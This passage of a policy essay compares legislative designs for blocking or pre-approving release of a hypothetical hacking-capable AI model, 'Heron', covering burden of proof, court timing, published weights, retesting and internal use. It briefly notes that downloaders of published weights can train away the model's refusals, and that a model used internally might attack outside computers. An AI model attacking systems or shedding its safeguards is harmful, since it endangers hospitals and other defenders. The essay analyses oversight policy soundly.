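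The court could act quickly if Commerce applied before the launch. Under the ordinary federal rules, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order within a day or two and then hold a fuller hearing. The order usually lasts up to 14 days. If the judge refused it, Tarn could start selling Heron while the case was still pending.

In June, Anthropic called for the government to be able to block models that pose "a significant risk of catastrophic harm". The October draft also requires the risk to be imminent, which is much harder to show for a model that nobody outside the company has used. Hashim complains that the draft could make dangerous releases harder to stop. The June order against Anthropic lends this some support, because the government cut off access with a letter, without having to persuade a judge first.

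### Approval before release

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Under the Act, Tarn could not release Heron without an approval, so officials would not have to act to keep it off the market.

Approval rules normally put the burden of proof on the applicant. Tarn would have to show that Heron was safe enough, so an inconclusive trial would count against it. To detect a 15-point difference reliably, Tarn would need about 280 people in each group instead of 40, and recruiting them could take months.

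The waiting time also depends on what happens when officials miss a deadline. If Tarn could release Heron after 60 days without an answer, a short-staffed agency might let dangerous models through unexamined. But if Tarn had to wait for an answer, the shortage could keep a harmless model off the market indefinitely.

Drug approval is a good comparison for the burden of proof. A drug company has to show that its product is safe and effective, and the US Food and Drug Administration can approve a drug on condition that only certain doctors or pharmacies supply it. The comparison works less well for timing, because the agency aims to decide on a standard application for a new drug in about ten months. If open-weight models stay six or seven months behind in hacking, people could download a model as capable as Heron before officials had decided. Test results for an AI model also go out of date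 faster than those for a drug, because people keep finding better tools to use with the model.

| | FRONTIER Act, July | Anthropic's draft | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would keep Heron off the market | An order from the Commerce Secretary | A judge's order, at Commerce's request | The lack of an approval |
| Who must prove what | The Secretary: adequate evidence of an imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce: a foreseeable and imminent risk | Probably Tarn: that Heron is safe enough |
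| Likely result if the evidence is evenly balanced | The order stands | Tarn releases Heron | Tarn waits |
| Time | Immediate in an emergency; up to 45 days before ordinary court review | Probably days for a temporary order and weeks for a full hearing | As long as approval takes |

The same test results could therefore lead to different outcomes under the three designs. The FRONTIER Act's approach seems best for a dispute like this one, because officials can act before the launch and their order expires if they cannot support it. Its main weakness is the long wait for a court.

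### The same model on different terms

A test of Heron's ability is not enough to decide which measure is right, because the danger also depends on who can use the model. The earlier hospital calculation multiplied the number of gangs, the model's success rate and the one-in-100 chance that a takeover becomes a disaster. The rows below keep Heron's success rate at 0.7 and change only the number of gangs that can use the model without safeguards.

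| Terms of release | Gangs a year | Expected disasters a year |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted defenders only | 2 | 0.014 |
| Public sale with account checks | 20 | 0.14 |
| Weights published | 500 | 3.5 |

With a limit of 0.1 disasters a year, Tarn could sell Heron to vetted defenders but would need stronger checks before selling it to the public. Publishing the weights would lead to 35 times as many expected disasters as the limit allows. The numbers of gangs are invented, but the ranking of these three options by risk is hard to dispute. Anyone who downloads the weights can run Heron without Tarn's account checks and can train away its refusals.

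Officials should therefore approve or restrict a model and its terms of release together. If they find Heron acceptable with identity checks in place, that finding should not allow Tarn to drop the checks six months later.

### Weights that nobody can recall

The government can suspend a model that runs on Tarn's servers, much as regulators can ground a type of aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months from March 2019, after two crashes. The grounding worked because the regulator knew which airlines had the planes. If Tarn publishes Heron's weights, thousands of people the government can't identify may have copies within hours.

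An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows about the order and acts together with them. The order could require Tarn to take down its download page, but it would not bind most people who already had copies.

The July text treats publishing weights as a "substantial modification", so Tarn would have to publish a new report on Heron. But Tarn may publish it "before, or concurrently with" the release, so officials could learn about the plan only when the files were already online. A court order would then come too late. Congress could fix this by requiring, say, 60 days' notice before a developer publishes the weights of a model above a hacking threshold.

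Publication is also where an approval rule makes the most sense. In the formula above, L is much larger for published weights because officials cannot stop the harm later. If publishing Heron could cause $10 billion of harm and a delay still costs $300 million, a 3% chance of real danger is enough to justify the delay. Requiring approval only for publication would not affect ordinary commercial releases, but it would burden researchers who rely on open models.

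### Retesting changed models

A developer can change a model many times after a test. Under the July text, adding a feature to Heron, or offering a service that lets customers train it further, may also count as a substantial modification if the change is significant enough to need a new risk assessment. The Under Secretary would write the detailed criteria and could order a new assessment after such a change.

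Retesting matters because a small update to Heron could give it an ability that the original test did not cover. Similarly, Boeing's 737 MAX was a new version of an approved aircraft, and investigators linked its two fatal crashes to flight-control software that Boeing had added.

But officials cannot repeat the full test after every update. If Tarn updated Heron ten times a year and each test took 30 days, testers would spend 300 days a year on this one model. They could instead rerun the few tasks Heron came closest to completing, and repeat the full test only if its score on those tasks rose.

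An emergency order automatically covers modified versions of a blocked model, so Tarn could not avoid the order by retraining Heron slightly and renaming it. The order also covers later models trained in substantial part on Heron's outputs. This would include harmless distilled copies as well as dangerous ones, unless the Secretary made an exception.

### Use inside the company

Tarn's engineers may use Heron for months before customers can. During that time, Heron might attack outside computers, or thieves might steal its weights. An approval rule that applies only at release would not prevent either. The rule might even encourage Tarn to keep a blocked model for its own research, where outsiders would see less of it.

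The July FRONTIER text covers internal use. Large developers would send officials a summary of the risks, normally every three months, and licensed assessors would examine internal use at the largest companies. The Secretary could also suspend internal use or development. But Tarn could use a new model internally for nearly three months before the next summary was due.

The SAFE AI Act would require tests before internal use and let CAISI set minimum levels of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models took against outsiders. Any order against internal use should still let engineers examine and repair the model, because otherwise Tarn could not fix the problem that led to the order.

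### Objections to a blocking power

Many people worry that an administration would use the power against companies it disliked. The June order against Anthropic makes this a serious concern, whatever the motive behind it, because a company cannot answer evidence it has not seen. The FRONTIER Act would require the government to give written reasons for an order, share the information behind it with the company at a hearing, and notify Congress within three days. It would also make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

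These protections have gaps. An administration could give another reason, such as export control, and argue that section 8 did not apply. The Secretary is a political appointee who must consult the Under Secretary but can ignore the advice. The duty to publish orders does not cover provisional ones. Two weeks before a launch, the threat of 45 days without ordinary court review might make Tarn give in. Congress could let a judge review provisional orders within ten days, which would protect companies without preventing a fast response.

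Blocking a model can also hurt defenders. Companies with early access to Mythos found and fixed more flaws in their software, and hospitals cannot use Heron to check their networks if it is blocked. Officials can usually address this problem by allowing only vetted defenders to use the model instead of banning it completely. They should include defenders abroad where possible, since the June order cut off all foreign nationals, including those who protect hospitals.

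Smaller companies have reason to fear that approval rules will protect the largest ones. Wren, the imaginary start-up that spends $2 billion a year on research and has no revenue, would spend nearly $500 million during a 90-day wait. Google could afford the delay much more easily. Neely warns that when companies write the rules, they tend to choose requirements they can meet. An emergency power would burden start-ups less because most models would never face an order. If Congress chooses approval, it could set firm deadlines and pay for small companies' evaluations.

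Foreign models are the hardest problem for blocking orders. An order under the FRONTIER Act might apply to an American cloud company that knowingly helped a foreign developer offer a blocked model. It would have little effect on model weights hosted abroad, so critics can fairly argue that blocking Heron only gives foreign developers time to catch up.

However, defenders can use the same time. A provisional order followed by one final order lasts at most 135 days (about four and a half months), less than the estimated six to seven months by which open-weight models lag in hacking. If hospitals used those months to repair the weaknesses Heron had found, the block would have been useful even though a free equivalent appeared later. Otherwise, it would only have postponed the attacks. Officials should therefore send the warning, and help hospitals act on it, on the day they block a model.
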